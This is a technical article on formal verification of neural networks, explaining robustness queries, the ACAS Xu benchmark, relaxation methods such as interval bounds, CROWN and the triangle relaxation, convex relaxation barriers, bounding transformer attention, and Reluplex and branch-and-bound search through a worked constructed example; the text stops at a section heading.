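# Formal verification of neural networks: how it works, why it fails, and whether interpretability helps

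## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

In formal verification, a program called a neural network verifier tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The set usually holds infinitely many inputs, such as all the images within a small change of one photograph or all the encounters between two aircraft at certain distances and speeds, so nobody can run the network on all of them. The verifier instead uses the network's weights to derive which outputs are possible.

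Much of the interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that even state-of-the-art classifiers can fail badly on them. A classifier can have this weakness and still score well on ordinary test data.

### Networks, scores and margins

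The basic case is the feedforward network, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers and never loop back. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple function, the activation function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer $i$ as

$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i),$$

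where $z_0$ is the input $x$, the last $z$ is the output $f(x)$, and training sets the weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. It is linear on each side of zero. If someone fixes, for every ReLU in a network, which side of zero its input lies on, what remains is a single linear function, and linear functions are easy to reason about. The trouble is that different inputs put the ReLUs on different sides.

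A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If a picture of a cat scores 5.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "car", its margin is 1.3. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a margin near zero means a small change in the scores could change the answer.

### Queries and answers

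A verification query has three parts: a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs, and a property that the outputs must satisfy on all of them. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of outputs with the property, the claim to prove is

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness: the predicted class stays the same for every input within a given distance $\epsilon$ of one input $x_0$. Distance here usually means the largest change in any single coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so $\mathcal{X}$ is a box with $x_0$ at its centre, and each pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. For an input that the network classifies correctly, local robustness comes down to one number. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*,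 state the condition as

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mu(x) > 0,$$

with $\mu(x)$ the margin at $x$. To prove robustness is to prove that the smallest margin anywhere in the box is above zero.

Such a proof covers only the stated property. A classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust but useless. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show the tension between safety and accuracy. It also distinguishes local properties, which concern the neighbourhood of one test input, from global properties, which are not tied to any particular input. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but for images they are hard even to write down, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could refer to.

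A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output violates the property. It can give two definite answers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. Anyone can confirm a sat answer by running the network once on the counterexample. An unsat answer is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs and rests on the verifier's own derivation. When two tools disagree in the annual verifier competition, the one that answered sat must produce a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

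A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that prints "unknown" for every query is sound. A verifier is complete if it reaches a definite answer on every query, given unlimited time. Liu and colleagues also require that any violation a complete verifier reports be real. Some fast methods do not meet this requirement. They compute a set of possible outputs somewhat larger than the true one, and when part of that set lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$, they cannot determine whether any actual input leads there. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed in this way but remain sound. The competition's scoring penalizes wrong answers but not missing ones. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout (a run stopped at its time limit without a definite answer) earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

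### ACAS Xu

The standard real-world example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the limited memory of certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested the verifier of the same name on an early prototype of these networks.

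Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, so the sign of the margin is reversed. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

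Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The third requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, if the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

Reluplex proved this property on all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours in total. Property 8, about consistency with the previous advisory, was false. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, so the property was at fault. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers almost the entire input range of one network, and on property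 1 for four of the 45 networks.

These timeouts occurred even though Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure, as a set of mathematical rules, is both sound and complete. Completeness guarantees an eventual answer but sets no useful limit on how long it takes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the implementation used floating-point numbers, which computers round. The researchers say that their checks on rounding error raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Numerical precision can matter for the network too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers on networks built to misbehave at one precision and not at another.

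They also checked local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary inputs and five distances. Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 of the first input, and 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025. At the fifth input it proved robustness at every distance, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1.

ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Properties 1 to 4 are now checked on all 45 networks.

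### Testing, attack and proof

Before anyone verified these networks, certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz and colleagues point out, such testing cannot prove that a continuous function has no faults between the tested points. A finer grid does not help much, because even 100 values for each of the five inputs make ten billion combinations and still leave gaps between them.

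Random tests are also a poor way to find the faults that matter most. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large. Adversarial attacks therefore search for them deliberately. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to the input would lower the margin fastest, makes that change, moves the result back into the allowed set if it is outside it, and repeats. If the margin falls below zero, the attack has found a counterexample. But failing to find an adversarial example does not certify that none exists, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes.

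One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, tests this directly. Its proposers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding, in order to expose tools that treat a failed attack as a proof. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network at evenly spread points and then optimises from the most promising ones. It can also answer unsat, but its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Sampled outputs always lie inside the true range of outputs, whereas a proof needs a range that is certain to contain the true one. A relaxation computes such a range.

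Results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, show how much harder it is to prove a property than to find a counterexample. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack followed by one round of fairly simple bounding. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs is by design, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that simple bounding could already prove. Even so, no comparably simple method came as close to α,β-CROWN on proofs as the gradient attack did on counterexamples.

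### A small network to follow

Real networks are too large to check by hand. The following one is a constructed example, made for illustration, and has the same form as one of the constructions that Troxell and colleagues use to generate queries with known answers. It has $P$ inputs $s_1, \dots, s_P$, each anywhere in $[-2, 1]$, and one output:

$$y = \frac14 + \frac1P \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big[\max(0, s_i + 1) - \max(0, s_i)\big].$$

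The property to prove is $y > 0$. The network has one hidden layer of $2P$ ReLUs, two for each input. If $y$ is the score of the correct class and the only other class always scores 0, then $y$ is the margin. The query is then a local robustness query, because the allowed inputs form a box with $\epsilon = \tfrac32$ around the point where every $s_i$ is $-\tfrac12$. At that point, $y = \tfrac34$.

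Whether the property holds depends on the bracket, and there are three cases.

- If $s_i \le -1$, both ReLUs output 0 and the bracket is 0.
- If $s_i$ lies between $-1$ and 0, only the first ReLU is above zero and the bracket is $s_i + 1$, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If $s_i \ge 0$, the bracket is $(s_i + 1) - s_i = 1$.

So every bracket lies between 0 and 1, and so does their average. The smallest possible output is $\tfrac14$, reached when every $s_i$ is at or below $-1$. The property holds for every $P$, so the correct answer to the query is unsat.

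Testing would not have established this. If the constant were 0 instead of $\tfrac14$, the property would be false, but only where every input is at or below $-1$. With $P = 20$ and inputs drawn uniformly at random, that happens about once in 3.5 billion draws, so 1.5 million random tests would miss it with a probability of about 99.96%. A gradient attack does far better. From the central point it succeeds at once, since lowering any $s_i$ lowers the output. From a random starting point it usually gets stuck, because the bracket is flat wherever $s_i$ is above 0 and the gradient gives no direction for that input. Only about one random start in 3,300 avoids this for all 20 inputs. A stuck attack on the false version looks much like an attack on the true version, which has no counterexample to find.

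The proof by cases was short because it used a fact about how the network works: the two ReLUs in each pair receive the same $s_i$, so the second can never exceed the first. A verifier that bounds the two separately doesn't use that fact, and may then compute a negative lower bound for a difference that is never negative, as Troxell and colleagues note for their version. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it carries out. The algorithm is plain from the formula in this example, but not in a trained network. Verifiers sometimes run out of time on trained networks, and in the main track of the 2026 competition even α,β-CROWN left about 200 of 3,373 queries without a correct answer. When that happens, does someone have to understand the network's mechanism to find the cause and fix it, or are measurements, better algorithms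 and different training enough?

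## Bounding a network's output over many inputs at once

Most verifiers use a relaxation to compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour the network can produce and usually some that it can't. Tighter relaxations allow fewer of these impossible behaviours but generally take longer to compute.

### Intervals

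The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron and carries both through the network layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the values entering a layer by a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for each coordinate. Multiplying by the weights $W$ and adding the constants $b$ gives

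$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because, in the worst case, every incoming number moves in whichever direction pushes the result furthest. The new bounds are $l = \mu' - r'$ and $u = \mu' + r'$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

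In the constructed network, each $s_i$ lies in $[-2, 1]$, so its centre is $-\tfrac12$ and its radius $\tfrac32$. The first ReLU of each pair receives $s_i + 1$, which lies in $[-1, 2]$, and outputs something in $[0, 2]$. The second receives $s_i$ and outputs something in $[0, 1]$. Their difference then has centre $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and radius $1 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$, which gives the range $[-1, 2]$. Averaging over the pairs changes nothing, and adding the constant gives

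$$-\tfrac34 \;\le\; y \;\le\; \tfrac94.$$

The true range is $[\tfrac14, \tfrac54]$. The property $y > 0$ holds, but the interval bound can't establish it, so the verifier answers "unknown".

The error enters at the subtraction, since $[0, 2]$ and $[0, 1]$ are exactly the ranges of the two ReLUs. A difference of $-1$ would require the first ReLU to output 0, which happens only when $s_i \le -1$, and the second to output 1, which happens only when $s_i = 1$. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input, so the calculation combines the worst case of one with the worst case of the other.

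Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss at the last layer by combining that layer with the property. Suppose one class scores $2h$ and the other scores $h$, where the hidden neuron $h$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Bounding the scores separately gives $[0, 2]$ and $[0, 1]$, so the lower bound on the margin is $-1$. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of $h$, which is never negative. This doesn't help with the constructed network, because its output is already the margin and the information is lost at the hidden layer.

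### Unstable neurons and the triangle

A better method has to relate each neuron's output to its input. Many ReLUs need no approximation because they are linear over their whole input range. If the upper bound $u$ on a ReLU's input is at most 0, the output is always 0, and if the lower bound $l$ is at least 0, the output equals the input. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, the ReLUs whose computed input range includes both negative and positive values. Loose bounds can make a ReLU count as unstable even if it never switches between outputting 0 and outputting its input on the allowed inputs. In the constructed network, all $2P$ ReLUs are unstable, and each one does switch.

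For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $h$, two lower bounds hold by definition: $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. For an upper bound, note that the graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so between $l$ and $u$ it never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. That line has slope $u/(u-l)$. Together the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

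These constraints enclose a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that no smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph over this range. Because every constraint is linear, finding the lowest output that satisfies them all is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

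Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the two outputs of a pair in the constructed network. The upper bound on the second ReLU is $h_2 \le \tfrac13(s_i + 2)$, and the lower bound on the first is $h_1 \ge \max(0, s_i + 1)$. The smallest difference that the triangles allow is therefore the minimum of

$$\max(0, s_i + 1) - \tfrac13(s_i + 2).$$

This is 0 at $s_i = -2$, falls to $-\tfrac13$ at $s_i = -1$, and rises to 1 at $s_i = 1$. So each pair contributes at least $-\tfrac13$, and $y \ge \tfrac14 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac1{12}$. This bound is much tighter than $-\tfrac34$, but it is still below zero, so the answer is still "unknown". At $s_i = -1$, the triangle allows the second ReLU to output as much as $\tfrac13$, although both ReLUs actually output 0 there.

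### Replacing each ReLU with a line

Solving linear programs for a whole network is slow. The triangles depend on $l$ and $u$, and getting the tightest values of these means solving separate programs for every hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues needed a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes to do it. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses no solver. It places one straight line above each activation function and one below, and then works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound:

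1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with a line in terms of its own input. Use the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative, since these are the worst cases.
3. Write those inputs in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

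The result is a single linear function $a^\top x + c$ that lies below the network's output everywhere in the input box. Its minimum over a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$ is

$$a^\top x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|.$$

Adding up coefficients before choosing a worst-case input lets opposing effects of the same input partly cancel, which interval bounds don't allow. Computing the lines for a layer requires that layer's $l$ and $u$, so the procedure first runs for every earlier layer, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers. But Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN bounds a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. DeepPoly, a closely related method, also accounts for floating-point rounding.

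For an unstable ReLU the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower boundary has a corner at zero, and one line cannot follow it, but any line $h \ge \alpha z$ with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. In the constructed network $h_1$ has a positive coefficient and $h_2$ a negative one, so the procedure gives

$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; \alpha(s_i + 1) - \tfrac13(s_i + 2) \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac13\right)s_i + \alpha - \tfrac23.$$

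Over $[-2, 1]$ the minimum of the right-hand side is $-\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is at least $\tfrac13$, and $2\alpha - 1$ if it is smaller. The bound on $y$ therefore depends heavily on the slope:

| Slope $\alpha$ | Bound on each pair | Bound on $y$ | Methods that choose it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-1$ | $-\tfrac34$ | none of those below |
| $\tfrac13$ | $-\tfrac13$ | $-\tfrac1{12}$ | α-CROWN |
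| $\tfrac23$ | $-\tfrac23$ | $-\tfrac5{12}$ | Fast-Lin, zonotopes |
| 1 | $-1$ | $-\tfrac34$ | CROWN, DeepPoly |

CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope $\alpha$ of each lower line to minimise the area between that line and the ReLU. That area is $\tfrac12\left(\alpha l^2 + (1-\alpha)u^2\right)$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 1$ when $u > |l|$ and at $\alpha = 0$ when $u < |l|$. Here $u = 2$ and $l = -1$, so the slope is 1, and the resulting bound is no tighter than the interval bound. Fast-Lin, an older method, gives both lines the slope $u/(u-l) = \tfrac23$ and gets a tighter bound on this network. However, Zhang and colleagues measured provable distances up to 26% larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin. The area rule is a sensible guess for a single neuron, but it ignores what the rest of the network does with that neuron's output.

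α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this procedure as a way to speed up complete verification. Starting from $\alpha = 1$ in the constructed network, the bound on each pair is $-\alpha$, so the gradient favours a smaller slope, and the bound improves until $\alpha$ reaches $\tfrac13$. At that point the coefficient of $s_i$ is exactly zero. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment without becoming unsound. In a deeper network the slopes also affect the $l$ and $u$ of later neurons. The α,β-CROWN team's entry in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues says that the tool optimises the bounds on intermediate layers together with the final one.

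Zonotopes offer another way to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

$$c + e_1 g_1 + e_2 g_2 + \dots + e_m g_m,$$

where $c$ is a fixed centre, the vectors $g_k$ (the generators) are also fixed, and each factor $e_k$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input contain the same factor, and linear layers introduce no error at all. At an unstable ReLU the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new factor for the position between them. The usual choice of lines has the same slope as in Fast-Lin, which is why the two share a row in the table.

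### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

No choice of slopes in the constructed network can raise the bound above $-\tfrac1{12}$, because every lower line lies on or below the lower edges of the triangle. Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this. They put the linear relaxation methods then in use into one framework, in which each method relaxes the activation functions separately, and showed that none can give a better bound than the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible $l$ and $u$ for each neuron. The same limit applies to methods that work on the dual problem, a standard reformulation of an optimisation problem that yields lower bounds directly. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

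To test whether the theoretical limit matters on real networks, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for the best triangle relaxation exactly, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. This took more than 22 years of processor time. They measured robust error, the share of test images for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the allowed box. For one digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained on adversarial examples, a gradient attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$ showed that robust error was at least 15.86%. An exact solver with an hour per problem showed that it was at most 34.37%. The best triangle relaxation could show only that it was at most 61.59%, compared with 71.34% for a fast method of the same family as CROWN. So for at least 27% of the test images, the exact solver proved robustness but no method in the framework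 could have.

The gap depends on the network. A classifier of the same size, trained with relaxation bounds in its loss (certified training), had a robust error of 14.45% at the same $\epsilon$, and the best triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%. The relaxation method is the same in both cases, so whether it is too loose for a proof depends on the weights that training produced.

Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to several sources. Relaxing each layer's activations over a box discards correlations between neurons in the same layer. A loose bound early in the network loosens the later ones, and every unstable neuron adds error. Complete verifiers reduce this last error by splitting a neuron's range at zero and treating the two sides as separate cases.

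Another way past the barrier is to still treat one neuron at a time but use more information about it. The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to the sum $z$ that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates the output to each number in the sum, and finds that the fast version of this method proves more than the strongest method confined by the barrier. An example from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows how this can help. The larger of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and if both lie in $[0, 1]$, so does the result. The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. But since both numbers are at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most $1 - x_2$, and adding this constraint lowers the bound to exactly 1. Earlier work that Mao and colleagues cite proves that the triangle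 gives inexact bounds for every ReLU network that computes this function, so rewriting the network would not have made its bounds exact.

Each ReLU in the constructed network receives only one number, so the more detailed relaxation of a single neuron is the same as the triangle relaxation. The bound therefore stays at $-\tfrac1{12}$.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The proof by cases used the fact that $h_1 \ge h_2$, which relates two neurons. Adding this linear constraint to the triangles raises the bound on each pair from $-\tfrac13$ to 0 and the bound on $y$ to $\tfrac14$. This proves the property, and the bound is exact.

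A multi-neuron relaxation finds constraints of this kind automatically. It computes, exactly or approximately, the convex hull of a group of neurons' joint behaviour, which is the smallest convex set containing every combination of values they can take. k-ReLU, the first such method, handles up to $k$ unstable neurons together. Mao and colleagues illustrate the gain with a network that uses two ReLUs to compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x)$. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, relaxing each ReLU separately with a triangle allows any result from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, while relaxing them together gives exactly 0.

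So a verifier can settle the constructed query without anyone understanding the network. A person who knew that the ReLUs in a pair share an input could write down $h_1 \ge h_2$ by hand, but a program that computes the convex hull of $(s_i, h_1, h_2)$ derives the same inequality from the weights. The program does need to group the right ReLUs. With $P = 20$ there are 40 ReLUs and 780 possible pairs, of which only 20 help. Those 20 are easy to recognise here because they are the only pairs whose ReLUs share an input. In a trained network, most neurons in a layer share many inputs to some degree, and since joint relaxations take much more computation to solve than triangles, a verifier can use only some of the groups.

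Larger groups don't remove the problem altogether. Mao and colleagues prove that even a relaxation that computes the exact convex hull of every layer can fail, and their proof happens to use the same two ReLUs as the constructed network. As $s_i$ goes from $-2$ to 1, the point $(h_1, h_2)$ stays at $(0, 0)$, then moves to $(1, 0)$, then turns and moves to $(2, 1)$. The straight line from the first of these points to the last passes through $(1, \tfrac12)$. No input produces that point, but every convex set that contains both ends of the line must also contain it. Now suppose that the next layers compute

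$$|h_1 - 1| + |h_2 - \tfrac12|.$$

This is at least $\tfrac12$ on the real path but 0 at the false point, which a relaxation that handles each layer separately cannot exclude later. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't avoid the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues build a network on which the relaxation fails. They insert layers that only copy their input, until the two parts that need to be considered together are too far apart to be relaxed together. A relaxation of the entire network at once would be exact, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that producing one is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues call their result a universal convex barrier, and have since had the proofs checked in Lean, a program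 for verifying mathematical arguments. The result establishes that every such relaxation has a large error on some network, but not how often trained networks are like that. In practice, multi-neuron relaxations have been more precise than triangle relaxations.

Every continuous function made of linear pieces can be written as a ReLU network whose range the layer-by-layer convex hull computes exactly. With the triangle relaxation, this is possible only for functions of a single variable. The construction doesn't help verify a given network, because it adds a final stage that clips the output to its exact minimum and maximum, which a verifier would need to compute in the first place. But since there are networks that compute complicated functions and have exact multi-neuron bounds, it may be possible to train one.

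### Why attention is harder

In a feedforward ReLU network, all the approximation happens at the activation functions, and everything between them is linear. That is not true of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector, and its attention layers combine information across them. For each token $i$, an attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them linear functions of the token's vector. It then computes

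$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle step is the softmax, which turns the scores $a_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

A verifier that bounds the scores has to bound products of two quantities that both vary with the input. If $q$ and $k$ are single numbers that each range over $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic bounds their product by $[-1, 1]$. But if both equal the same input $t$, the product is $t^2$, which is never negative. This is the same loss as in the pairs of ReLUs. Linear bounds reduce it only partly, because no plane can match the curved surface of a product. Each score is a sum of $d$ such products, and the last step multiplies the weights by the values, both of which vary with the input.

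Softmax adds another difficulty because each weight depends on every score in its row. Bounding the weights separately ignores that they add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the lower bounds already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger than the second by 0.2.

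A verifier can skip the softmax if it only needs to determine which token receives the largest weight, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Troxell and colleagues use this to build attention queries with known answers. They choose the network so that the highest score in each row has a large enough lead to stay highest under any allowed change to the input, then separately bound how far the attention output can move.

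α,β-CROWN accepts transformers and applies linear bounds to these operations. Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace the linear bounds with polynomial zonotopes, which allow factors to be multiplied together, so that a product of a query and a key needs no approximation. In the first layer of a small transformer, this let them prove that the most-attended token stays the same in about 28 percentage points more cases than CROWN, on average. The price is growth. Multiplying a set with $m$ generators by one with $n$ creates $mn$ new terms, and when the method goes through a large transformer layer by layer, it becomes impractical after a single layer.

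To cover deeper layers, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function around the original input and adds an allowance for the error. In practice, this allowance is an estimate from samples multiplied by a safety factor. In 450 checks, no counterexample to the resulting claims was found, but an estimate from samples can be too small, so the results for deeper layers are weaker than proofs. The method is also slow, taking about 2,700 seconds per input on GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019 with 355 million parameters. It certified 41.1% of cases on that model, while random sampling combined with gradient attacks found no violation in 90.9%.

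## Splitting into cases, and why the cost can grow exponentially

When a relaxation doesn't settle a query, a complete verifier divides the query into cases. Once a case specifies whether each ReLU's input is above or below zero, a linear program can solve it exactly. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ such cases. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a verifier can't check them one at a time. It has to settle huge groups of cases together, and sometimes it can't find groups that are large enough.

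### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false decisions with a procedure for another kind of reasoning, in this case linear arithmetic. That procedure is the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every variable a value, looks for one that is outside its bounds, corrects it, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Katz and colleagues adapted this method to ReLUs by giving each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allowing values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

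The paper's example network computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The task is to determine whether some $x$ in $[0, 1]$ gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the output equation true, it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
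3. That input equals $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5.
4. The second ReLU's input equals $-x$, so it becomes $-0.5$. Its output is 0, which is correct.

Every constraint now holds, so the solver returns sat without splitting. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Proving property 3 on 42 networks took 52,080 splits.

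Reluplex can also undo several splits at once. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the fifth split caused the contradiction, no choice at the sixth, seventh or eighth could have avoided it, and Reluplex discards all three. This technique, called conflict analysis, has long been used in SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula with true-or-false variables can be made true.

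Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, all satisfiable. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Another approach hands the whole query to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $h$, add a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

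$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

These constraints force $h = z$ if $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0$ if $\delta = 0$, so the encoding is exact. The other ReLUs need no binary variable.

The solver begins by letting $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating $\delta$ from the last two constraints then gives $h \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$, which is the upper edge of the triangle. So the solver starts from the triangle relaxation and tightens it by fixing binary variables at 0 or 1.

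How well this works depends on $l$ and $u$. Katz and colleagues also tested Gurobi, a commercial solver, with an encoding that replaced both bounds with one very large constant $M$. The relaxed upper edge is then $h \le (z + M)/2$. At $s_i = -1$ in the constructed network, the triangle lets the second ReLU of a pair output up to $\tfrac13$. With $M = 1000$, the limit would be 499.5 until the solver tightened the bounds itself. Gurobi answered three of the eight queries in a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it had to split. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with bounds computed by α-CROWN in place of $M$.

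### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers run a loop called branch and bound, which keeps a list of open cases. At the start, the only case is the whole query.

1. Take an open case and compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation.
2. If the bound is above zero, close the case. If the verifier finds a counterexample, stop and answer sat.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, one with the neuron's input at or above zero and one with it at or below zero.
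4. Repeat until no case is open, then answer unsat.

The cases form a tree, and the closed ones are its leaves. The running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time to bound each one. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases but usually makes each one slower to bound. If the loop stops early, the lowest bound among the current cases is still a valid bound for the whole query.

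A verifier can split an input's range instead of a neuron's. This tends to suit networks with few inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The choice of which neuron to split doesn't affect the answer but can greatly affect the number of cases. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds that each would actually produce, and picks the best. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules on three image classifiers, keeping everything else the same. Filtered smart branching reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 on one classifier and from 205 to 41 on another.

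### Counting the cases in the constructed network

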